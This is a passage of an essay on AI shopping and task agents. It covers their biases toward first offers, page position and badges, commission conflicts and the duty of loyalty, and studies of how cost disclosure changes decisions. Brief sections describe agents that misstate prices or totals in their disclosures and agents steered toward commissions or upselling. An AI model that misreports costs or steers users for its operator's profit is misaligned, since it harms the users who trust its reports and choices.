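*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese retailer JD.com, is closer to ordinary shopping. It gave 11 agents 291 tasks, such as assembling a computer or a group meal, each with a budget and five or six coupons. GPT-5.5 chose the best coupons for its basket 94.2% of the time when it reasoned first and only 39.2% when it didn't. Since reasoning uses tokens, an agent may need to spend more on compute to save money on the purchase. But reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 64.3% to 27.1%.

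GPT-5.5 with reasoning did better than any other agent, but it met all the requirements in only 61.2% of tasks. It left out or misstated a price, discount or total in almost one task in ten, which would make its disclosure wrong even if the purchase was a good one. The coupon score covers only the basket the agent picked, so an agent could get a perfect score while buying needlessly expensive goods.

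### First offers, page position and badges

An agent that must ask sellers for prices may stop at the first reply. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Every model they tested chose the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3% of the time.

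When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they wanted minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations filled the agents' working memory and made an early bad offer more likely.

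A developer can reduce this problem by blocking payment until three quotes have arrived or a deadline has passed. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer saves time but has no basis for telling the user that the price is good.

Agents can also choose badly when every price is on the same page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products at once. In one test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest in about 9% of trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time. Missing a 1% discount costs the buyer little, and the models made far fewer mistakes when the discount was larger.

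Page position and badges had much larger effects. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels, then estimated how each affected the choices of three models. The table shows how a label changed the chance that a model would choose a product it would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" badge | Price rise that would offset the badge |
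|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

The last column is calculated from the statistical model, in which a product's appeal depends on the logarithm of its price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge adds 1.060 to a product's appeal and the price coefficient is −1.623. A seller who gains the badge could therefore multiply the price by e^(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, and Claude Sonnet 4 would be just as likely to choose the product. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

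The small penalty for sponsored products is reassuring, but sponsorship usually also buys a better position on the page, which can easily outweigh that penalty. Agents can reasonably give a badge some weight, since it may indicate quality. Allouah and colleagues assigned page position at random, so it carried no information about quality.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, even when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained. A more reliable fix is to have software remove the labels, sort the products that meet the user's need by total price, and make the agent justify any choice other than the cheapest. Newer models are probably less biased, but one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to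 the top, so developers should repeat such tests after every update.

### Who gains from the dearer choice

No one paid the agent to make these mistakes, but a company that sells tokens earns more when its agent uses an expensive model or takes extra steps. A company that earns commissions makes more when its agent picks a more expensive product. With a 5% commission, steering a user from a $450 room to an equally good $600 one earns the company an extra $7.50 and costs the user an extra $150. A flat monthly subscription creates the opposite problem, because the provider saves money by using a model that is too weak for the job.

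The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes research that compares an agent supplied by a shop or platform to rented bowling shoes. Such an agent is convenient and suited to that shop or platform, but its owner has a reason to design it to benefit the seller. An agent that the user brings avoids that conflict, although its developer may still earn commissions.

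*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot got far more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, those who had talked to the chatbot showed no significant sign of valuing their books less, so it is less clear that the steering hurt anyone. Steering could do more harm when the purchase is a $600 hotel room rather than an e-book.

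OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal of its own. The rule is at root level, so developers and users can't override it. Under this rule, an agent could recommend a larger model because a smaller one had failed a trial, but not because OpenAI would earn more.

The rule doesn't cover retailers' revenue, so a shopping app could tell the model to recommend only shops that pay a commission. OpenAI gives developers' instructions priority over users' and acknowledges that users may not see the developers' instructions and may have different goals. It commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, but only encourages outside developers to do the same.

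### The duty of loyalty

Agency law has dealt with the same conflict among human agents for centuries. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules. An agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person it represents, in everything connected with their relationship. It may not take a material benefit from a third party in a deal it handles for the principal unless the principal consents. The consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement.

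English courts enforce the duty strictly. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a consultancy negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and collected a €10 million commission from the seller without properly disclosing it to them. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the commission belonged to the investors.

An AI system can't owe this duty, because the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and a program has no money to pay with. The question is whether the company that runs the agent should owe it.

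The case for such a duty is strong when an agent buys things. The user hands over both the search and the choice, so they can't see the options the agent passed over. The company knows its commissions and can test its agent thousands of times, while the user sees one purchase. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued more broadly that online companies owe duties of loyalty and care to people who trust them with their data.

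Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' when the company profits from steering users. This is a serious problem for a company that makes its money from advertising. It is less serious for a buying agent, because the law can ban a specific hidden payment without settling whom the whole company serves, and because human brokers also work for companies with shareholders.

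Another objection is that a strict ban on commissions could leave poorer users without an agent, because commissions may pay for agents that people would otherwise have to buy. Disloyalty is also hard to prove from a single purchase, since a bias like those in the mock shop may lead an agent to choose an expensive room. Companies could also bury the user's consent in their terms of service, which would make the duty of loyalty nearly worthless.

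A narrow duty would meet most of these objections. The company could keep its commissions if the agent disclosed them for each purchase, next to the cheapest option that met the user's need, for instance "We earn $30 on this room and nothing on the $450 one". The company should also withhold commission rates from the model while it chooses. An auditor could then submit the same requests with the commissions switched between hotels and check whether the recommendations shift toward the hotels that pay more.

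## What people do when they are shown costs

A good forecast and a cheaper option don't help a user who ignores them. Experiments that show costs to only some people help estimate how often disclosure changes a decision, which is the *p* in the threshold rule. Nearly all of these experiments come from outside AI, in hospitals, ticket sales, lending and phone billing.

### Doctors who see the price of a test

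Doctors who order blood tests spend other people's money, as do employees who approve an agent's run on a company account. *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering* (Feldman, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore on whether seeing prices changes what doctors order. The researchers randomly divided 61 laboratory tests into two groups. For six months from November 2009, the ordering system displayed a fee next to each test in one group, based on the amount allowed by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Compared with the same months a year earlier, orders for the priced tests fell from 3.72 to 3.40 per patient per day, or 8.6%. Orders for the unpriced tests rose from 1.15 to 1.22, or about 6%.

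Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, known as the PRICE trial. For a year, three University of Pennsylvania hospitals displayed Medicare fees for 30 of 60 groups of tests, chosen at random. The data covered 142,921 admissions, including those from the year before. Orders for the priced tests rose by 0.05 per patient per day relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.002 to a rise of 0.09. This interval excludes a fall anywhere near the 0.32 seen at Johns Hopkins. Any saving was probably no more than 42 cents per patient per day, the favourable end of its own confidence interval.

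Part of the difference may come from which tests were randomly assigned to show prices at Johns Hopkins. The priced group received more than three times as many orders as the unpriced group, so it probably contained most of the common tests. If doctors cut back on routine tests that winter for some other reason, such as new guidance, orders in the priced group would have fallen further even without prices. This error is less likely at the Pennsylvania hospitals, where the two groups had followed similar trends before prices appeared.

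Repeating orders probably matter too. At one of the Pennsylvania hospitals, 91% of residents (doctors in training) blamed unnecessary tests on entering a repeating daily order on the day of admission. A doctor who did that saw the price once, and the tests then continued for days. In intensive care, decisions change faster and doctors may rely less on repeating orders. Patients who spent time there had 0.16 fewer priced tests a day relative to the unpriced ones, while other patients had 0.13 more. These comparisons were exploratory. A user who approves a recurring agent job once is in much the same position as a doctor with a repeating order.

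Doctors may also have overestimated some prices and underestimated others. Orders fell slightly for the most expensive quarter of tests and rose slightly for the cheapest quarter. Someone who learns that a test costs less than they thought has good reason to order it more often, so a price display could improve decisions without saving any money. Sedrak and colleagues also note that prices appeared on every order, including clearly necessary ones, which may have weakened their effect on the rest.

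Both trials randomised tests instead of doctors, so every doctor saw some prices. If those prices made doctors more careful about all tests, comparing priced with unpriced tests would understate the effect. If doctors swapped a priced test for an unpriced one, the comparison would overstate it.

Other studies mostly point to a small reduction in costs or orders. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians’ ordering behaviour* (Roedbro and Jervelund, 2025) summarises two older reviews. In the first, 10 of 15 studies found a significant fall in costs or orders, and in the second, 7 of 9 did. In the first review, costs fell more often (9 of 13 studies) than the number of orders (3 of 8), which would make sense if doctors switched to cheaper tests.

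Roedbro and Jervelund also reviewed five European studies. The two-month studies reported reductions of 10.7% to 22%, and the longer ones reported 3.7% to 6.1%, so the effect may fade. But the designs were weak. In a French intensive care unit, the cost of tests per admission fell from €341 to €266, but the average stay also fell from ten days to seven, so the cost per day rose from about €34 to €38. None of the five studies checked whether skipping tests harmed patients.

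Results from general practice are no stronger. The review *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns* describes a study in which orders fell by 1% to 2.6% for 5 of 27 tests, and for only one of the six expensive ones. In the Netherlands, *Effect of a price display intervention on laboratory test ordering behavior* found that showing prices slowed the rise in orders, but not by a statistically significant amount overall. A reasonable guess is that showing only a price to someone who isn't paying reduces orders by a few percent at most in the long run.

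### Ticket buyers who see fees early or late

The effect was much larger when people were spending their own money. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment at StubHub, a US ticket resale website. In August 2015, StubHub randomly divided several million visitors into two groups for about ten days. One group saw prices with all fees included from the first page. The other saw only the sellers' prices while browsing and learned about StubHub's fee, roughly 15%, at checkout before paying.

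| Measure | Change when fees appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |

Showing the fees early cut spending by about 17% compared with showing them late. The experiment also allows a rough estimate of *p*. If everyone who bought with early fees would also have bought with late ones, then 0.141/1.141 of the late-fee buyers, or about one in eight, would not have bought if they had seen the full price from the start. Others would have chosen cheaper seats, so *p* was at least 12%, even though regular customers could have predicted the fee.

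Visitors who didn't see the fee until checkout were 19% more likely to select a ticket than visitors who saw the full price from the start. Those who reached checkout were almost 45% less likely to pay, but so many more of them got that far that sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter went back to look at other tickets, perhaps because they would have had to work out the fee on each one.

Buyers' experience did little to reduce the effect of showing fees late. Among people who had visited the site at least ten times, late display still raised spending by 15%. When StubHub began showing fees late to everyone that September, buyers who had already had ten days of late display spent about as much as buyers encountering it for the first time. Users of AI agents may be just as slow to learn that the first figure they see is usually too low.

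An earlier StubHub experiment randomised when fees appeared by soccer match instead of by visitor. People were about 12% less likely to buy when the fees appeared early, but with only 99 matches this could be chance (*p*-value 0.076). Blake and colleagues also cite a study of more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema chain, some of whom saw the surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. Those customers were more likely to start a purchase but also more likely to drop out, and sales ended up the same. A likely reason for the different result is that a cinema customer has usually picked one film and can easily reconsider it, while a StubHub buyer has to compare dozens of seats again.

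An agent that picks a ticket and shows the total only in a final confirmation prompt puts its user in the same position as the late-fee group. The user sees the total before committing, but by then has a particular seat in mind and would have to send the agent to search again. A cost range would probably influence the user more during planning, while the budget and the choice of seats are still open.

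### Borrowers who see fees add up

Payday lenders make small loans due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers renew them repeatedly. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse report a field experiment at a national US chain of these lenders. They printed information on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash.

One envelope showed the total fees in dollars. A $300 loan cost $45 for two weeks. Renewing it for three months cost $270, compared with $15 in interest on a credit card. Another compared the loan's annual percentage rate with the rates on other kinds of credit. A third showed how often typical borrowers renew.

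| Envelope | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle |
|---|---|
| Fees added up in dollars | $55 (23%) |
| Annual percentage rates | $38 (16%) |
| Typical renewals | $28 (12%) |

These figures come from *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a poverty research centre at MIT. The differences between the envelopes may be partly chance, but the order makes sense because a borrower who thinks of the fee as $45 is considering one loan, and $270 is closer to what many people end up paying. An agent that plans hundreds of small paid calls should also show the total first.

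Borrowers got the envelope after they had taken out the loan, so it could affect only their later borrowing. Bertrand and Morse found that the dollar figures reduced take-up of new payday loans by 11% over the next four months. They took no position on whether better disclosure would be enough to fix payday lending, but noted that the policy costs little. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, was enthusiastic but warned that the experiment held lenders' behaviour fixed. If every lender had to use such envelopes, some would presumably look for ways to offset their effect.

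### Patients who have to look the price up

In the studies so far, people saw the cost without having to look for it. Sunita Desai and colleagues studied what happens when people have to look it up, in *Association Between Availability of a Price Transparency Tool and Outpatient Spending* (2016). Two large US employers gave their staff a website that compared what different providers charged for the same care. Only about 10% of those eligible used it in the first year. Outpatient spending (on care without a hospital stay) at the two companies rose by $59 more per person than among similar employees of companies without the tool.

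The tool probably didn't cause that rise. If it had, each of the 10% who used it would have had to spend about $590 more, on top of average outpatient spending of roughly $2,000. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the employers are a more plausible explanation. But the result makes a large saving from the tool unlikely.

*The impact of hospital price and quality transparency tools on healthcare spending*, a systematic review, lists two studies with different results. In 2017, Desai and others found no effect on spending when such a tool became available to public employees and retirees in California, in a study of 843,533 people. About 12% of those eligible used it. In 2014, Sze-jung Wu and colleagues evaluated a more active approach by an insurer. When a doctor referred a patient to an expensive provider for an MRI scan, the insurer phoned the patient, named a cheaper provider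 nearby and offered to move the appointment. The average cost per scan fell by $220, or about 19%, relative to areas without the programme.

Wu and colleagues didn't randomise either, so the 19% is less certain than a trial result. Still, the gap between the website and phone call results is wide enough to take seriously. Patients who got a call didn't have to search and could accept the cheaper scan in a few words. An agent can make it just as easy by putting the cheaper option in the same message as the price and booking whichever one the user picks. A link to a spending dashboard is more like the website, because users have to look for the information themselves.

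### Phone alerts and companies that change their prices

Disclosure also changes what companies charge. Phone plans used to include a monthly allowance of minutes and a high price for each minute beyond it, so customers who lost count could get an unexpectedly large bill. Under an agreement with the US communications regulator, carriers had until April 2013 to start alerting customers who used up their allowance. Michael Grubb and Matthew Osborne estimated the effect of these alerts in *Cellular Service Demand* (2015), using several years of phone bills from students at a US university.

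Grubb and Osborne found that phone customers paid little attention to how much they had already used, so they would learn something new from an alert. Customers also underestimated how much they would call and how much their calling would vary from month to month, which cost them an average of $42 a year. But in the researchers' model, alerts left the average customer about $33 a year worse off, because carriers that earned less from overage charges would raise their monthly fees.

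The $33 is a prediction from a model based on students' calls in the early 2000s, and nobody has measured it. Companies don't always reprice this way. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a 2009 US law limiting credit card fees saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. They found no sign that banks made up for it with higher interest rates.

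An AI company that earns much of its revenue from long, wasteful runs is in a similar position to the carriers. If cost warnings stop those runs, the company may charge more for tokens or subscriptions. Careful users, who gain little from the warnings, would then pay more, but the advertised price would be a better guide to what people pay overall. Experiments that show a warning to a few thousand users can't detect such a price increase, because no company changes its prices for so few people.

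### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider believe that results like Desai's are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws requiring companies to inform people before a decision mostly don't work, and that better drafting won't fix them.

They argue that a disclosure has to get through too many steps. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, the company must present them well, and the person must notice them, understand them and use them. If each of these five steps works 70% of the time, all five work together only 17% of the time. They also argue that most people dislike making complicated decisions and avoid studying for them, and that many can't read or calculate well enough to use the information they get. A disclosure may contain too much to absorb,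 and even a short one competes with all the others a person sees that day. An agent that sends 40 cost warnings a week would have the same problem and add to approval fatigue.

They think simplification doesn't solve this, because a shorter form doesn't make a complicated choice simpler. They also think lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends nobody, so it can replace more effective rules.

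The main reply is that disclosure works under certain conditions. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that people use information when it reaches them as they are deciding, in a form that fits how they already decide. In *TMI?* (2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Ryan Bubb objected to their general verdict and argued that the best design for disclosure is still an open question. This side of the debate offers three conditions that an agent could meet: good timing, simplicity and an alternative the person can actually take.

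The table compares the studies above with those conditions. The last row is a second result from Agarwal and colleagues. The 2009 law also required card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments.

| What people saw | When | Alternative next to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prices, Johns Hopkins | While ordering | None | Orders down 8.6% |
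| Test prices, Pennsylvania | While ordering | None | No overall change |
| StubHub prices with fees | From the first page, not at checkout | Other tickets with full prices | Spending down about 17% |
| Payday fees in dollars | After one loan, before the next | Credit card | Borrowing down 23% |
| Medical price website | Only if they looked | Cheaper providers | No saving |
| Phone call about an MRI scan | Before the appointment | One cheaper provider | Cost down about 19% |
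| Interest savings on card statements | With the monthly bill | Faster repayment | No change in total payments |

The results in this table contradict any general claim that cost disclosure fails. Showing StubHub's fees early changed the behaviour of people who were about to see the same total anyway. The payday envelopes worked on borrowers with little money and often little financial education, although Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument suggests that such borrowers would ignore them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that a single dollar figure is much simpler than the medical consent forms and loan documents they mainly criticise, and that no law required the envelopes.

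The card statement is harder for their critics to explain. The law required it, and it gave people a simple figure and an alternative when they were deciding how much to pay. The share of accounts paying the suggested amount rose slightly, but total payments didn't change. The fee limits in the same law saved billions. One explanation is that many people who make minimum payments can't afford to pay more, so the alternative wasn't really available to them.

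The three conditions also can't explain why Johns Hopkins and Pennsylvania differed, since both hospitals showed similar prices at the same point in the order. Nor can they explain why the payday envelope worked despite arriving after the loan. Most of these studies changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which condition mattered. The evidence is best for timing, because StubHub randomly assigned millions of visitors and changed only when the fees appeared. Having an alternative available probably matters too, but the evidence comes from comparing different programmes with different people.

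The card law gives agent developers a reason to offer a cap as well as an estimate, since a cap also protects users who never read the estimate.

### Experiments with AI agents

Few experiments have tested this with AI agents, and no published study appears to have randomly shown some users an agent's expected cost before a run and hidden it from others. Bai and colleagues suggest that even a rough forecast would be enough to warn users or ask for approval before an expensive run, but they tested the forecasts, not how users respond to them. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) had agents make real payments for data on a budget and write expense reports, but no one decided whether to approve the purchases.

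The closest experiment is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 Americans who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, including two purchases, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only the actions an automatic reviewer flagged, and the third first set its own rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, one of which was spending money. Every request to spend money included the amount.

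| Unrequested purchase | Every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 approved | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 approved | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

Overall, people approved the insurance 49% of the time and the lounge pass 43% of the time, even though the prices were clearly stated. An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, since some travellers do want insurance. The money was imaginary, which probably made people more willing to spend it. Because everyone saw the amounts, the experiment can't show how many would have approved without seeing them.

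Yan found that the group that approved all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. That is less than half the 20 seconds assumed earlier for an interruption, and too short to compare alternatives. In the group that set its own rules, 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending, then approved most of the purchases the assistant proposed. They saw fewer requests than the first group, so approval fatigue alone can't explain their higher approval rate. Perhaps they trusted the requests that reached them because they had set the rules. Some of that group joined in a later round of recruitment without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

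People also differ a lot in what they want an agent to ask about. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people role-play shoppers and judge how far an agent could go in 270 cases involving clothes and hotels. Even when the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, participants did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. In 33 of those, they wanted the agent to confirm first. Agreement was lowest on price and on how well the product suited the shopper's taste.

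The AI models in the same study treated price very differently. When told they could buy without checking, they bought about equally often at 12% and at 90% of the shopper's stated limit, and almost never above it. An agent like that won't pause before making a purchase that uses most of the budget, although many users would want it to.

Shimizu and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on each person's own answers. After 30 to 40 answers, it correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. This is a moderate gain over always predicting "no", which would be right about two-thirds of the time because people allowed the purchase in only about a third of cases. For the one person they tested, answers about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. An agent could reasonably learn its threshold from a user's early decisions, but it would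 need to learn a separate one for each kind of purchase.

### Choosing between AI models by energy use

Some experiments have shown people how much energy an AI system uses, which is the nearest published substitute for its price. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the UK to choose between a chatbot with five stars for performance and one with three. A random half also saw an energy label for each chatbot, graded from A to G like the label on a fridge. The five-star chatbot got an F and the three-star chatbot a B. The labels raised the share who chose the three-star chatbot from 4.7% to 39.3%.

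This effect is far larger than any in the hospital studies, and it fits the conditions set out above. The label was a single letter shown at the moment of choice, with the better option right next to it. People also gave up very little by choosing the greener model for a short task in an experiment that paid them £1. Someone with a report due in an hour might well choose differently.

Both chatbots were secretly the same model, GPT-4o mini, but median satisfaction was 5.33 among people who had chosen the greener, three-star version and 6.00 among the others. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning people were less satisfied because they expected less. That is plausible, but people picked their own chatbot, so those who chose the greener one may be harder to please. An agent that recommends a cheaper model should still be careful about calling it "basic" if a trial shows that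 it does the job equally well.

In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) followed 11 people for five days as they used a chatbot with three energy modes and an estimate of energy use before each message. The participants sent 56% of their messages in the most efficient mode. By the researchers' estimate, they used 47% less energy than if they had sent everything in the most powerful mode. But nobody used the chatbot without the estimates, and people might have chosen the efficient mode for simple questions anyway. The participants also came from the researchers' own contacts and got reminders twice a day.

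The most powerful mode handled fewer than a quarter of the messages but accounted for about 89% of the energy. For agents, changing people's minds about a few high-energy runs would therefore save far more energy than warning them about every low-energy one.

### The experiment that is missing

A company that runs agents could fill the main gap quickly by randomly assigning users to one of three groups just before a paid run. The first group would see a bare confirmation prompt, the second a cost range, and the third a cost range with a cheaper alternative. If 5% of users decline the run in one group and 10% in another, about 430 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The third group is the most valuable because no study described here isolates the effect of showing an alternative alongside a price.

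The share of users who decline would be a poor measure of success on its own because, as the Pennsylvania hospitals suggest, accurate prices can lead people to use more of something that turns out to be cheap. The company should also ask users, once they have the result and the bill, whether they would make the same choice again.

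## Writing the disclosure

No published experiment appears to have compared different wordings of an agent's cost estimate, so the best guidance comes from research on forecasts, official statistics and software projects.

### A range around a typical figure

Giving a numerical range lowers people's trust in an estimate only slightly, despite the common worry that admitting uncertainty makes people distrust a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning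 by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people.

The range should come with a central figure. In one experiment, a range alone reduced trust in the number, while a range next to a central figure did not significantly change it. Readers thought a number labelled only "estimated" was as certain as one without the label, so a user who sees "Estimated cost: $212" may well take it for a quote.

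Unlike unemployment figures, a cost estimate is a forecast. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested forecasts, such as the total points in a football game, in 12 studies with 17,615 people. In 11 of the studies, people followed the forecast more when it included a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This suggests that an agent can be honest about its uncertainty without making users less likely to follow its estimate, but a range could also make a bad forecast more persuasive.

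Some users already want ranges. In *Predict token usage / cost for a prompt*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user named whe asked for a likely cost range before each prompt runs. The reply was that this is doable but not easy.

The typical cost should come first because of anchoring, people's tendency to start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), an early version of the classic text, describes their best-known demonstration, in which people spun a wheel of fortune and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Similarly, a message that opens with a $2,000 spending limit could make a $210 job look cheap.

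### How wide the range should be

Readers tend to prefer narrow ranges, even when they are wrong. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe an experiment from their 1995 paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. People compared two estimates of how many members the United Nations had in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although they knew the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred "140 to 150".

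That preference is reasonable for a quiz question, since 145 is close to 159 and "50 to 300" is nearly useless. It is riskier when estimating a bill, because the user pays for the error. Yaniv and Foster also point out that a forecaster gets credit for a precise answer immediately, while the error is discovered later.

Software managers also prefer narrow estimates to wider ones that are right more often. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken showed 37 software professionals the records of two developers who both claimed 90% confidence in their effort estimates. One gave narrow ranges that included the actual effort in three of five tasks, and the other gave wider ranges that included it in four. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the first developer.

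In three industrial projects, developers estimated minimum and maximum effort for each activity, and the actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside that range. It fell within the range for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. When students gave "90%" ranges, the actual effort fell within them 62% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues also asked 105 students for ranges at confidence levels of 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%, and the typical width was practically the same at every level. The stated chance should therefore come from past records, as it should for agents.

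An agent without suitable records should be free to say so. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little often give more precise answers than their own confidence supports, and that a "don't know" option lets them avoid this. An agent could write, "I have no similar jobs to go by. May I spend up to $10 on a trial?" If the developer still wants a range, it may help to ask the model separately for a cost the job will probably exceed and one it will probably stay under. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people gave wider ranges when asked separate questions of this kind.

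Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, proposes making estimates as informative as possible while keeping the stated probability accurate. This doesn't settle what share of cases the range should cover. In the earlier example of 20 past jobs, $3.30 to $7.30 covers about half the jobs, and $2.40 to $12.40 covers about four in five. The wider range is better when asking a user to approve the spending, because nearly one job in four would cost more than $7.30.

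If a range has a low stated chance of being right, users probably won't correct for that themselves. Gaertig and Simmons found that it made no difference whether a range had a 75% or a 95% chance of being right. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, halving or doubling the range had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed.

A range is too wide if the user would say yes at one end and no at the other. A user who would pay $5 but not $12 needs a narrower range, which a small trial may provide. The range is already narrow enough for a user who would happily pay $12.40.

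### Which unit to use

The main figure should be the total in the user's own currency, including the cost of the agent's computation. An hourly rate leaves out the number of hours, and few users know what a million tokens cost. Other people's time should appear on a separate line, in hours.

AI Design Patterns' *Pre-Task Cost Estimate*, a guide for interface designers, recommends showing a range before the run and comparing it with the actual cost afterwards. But its demonstration displays exact figures of 5,025 tokens and $1.76. At GPT-5's output price, 5,025 tokens cost about five cents. A total of $1.76 would require a much more expensive model or a cost that the display leaves out, and most users couldn't spot the discrepancy.

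Rounding the estimate also helps, because "$150 to $340" is easier to read than "$151.37 to $338.90" and doesn't suggest that the agent can forecast to the cent.

### How to state the risk

Words such as "likely" are a poor way to state a risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for chances above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting the official range next to each phrase still left 41% of interpretations outside that range, down from 53%.

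*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Telling users that a job is "very unlikely to fail" could therefore put them off a safe job, and they might think a hopeless one is worth trying even when told it is "very likely to fail".

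Language models add a second source of confusion because they can use words like "possible" for different probabilities than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models' estimates mostly matched people's, but their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. If an agent wrote "failure is possible" about a job with an even chance of failing, the average reader would underestimate the risk. People also differ from one another, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%.

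A count from the records, such as "3 of the last 20 produced nothing usable", avoids the problem. It also shows how few cases the estimate is based on, which "15%" does not. The agent should also define failure, since a job that sorts 90% of the photos may or may not count as one. Budescu and colleagues similarly advise defining events precisely. For purchases, the agent should say whether the user can get a refund, and until when.

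### How many alternatives to offer

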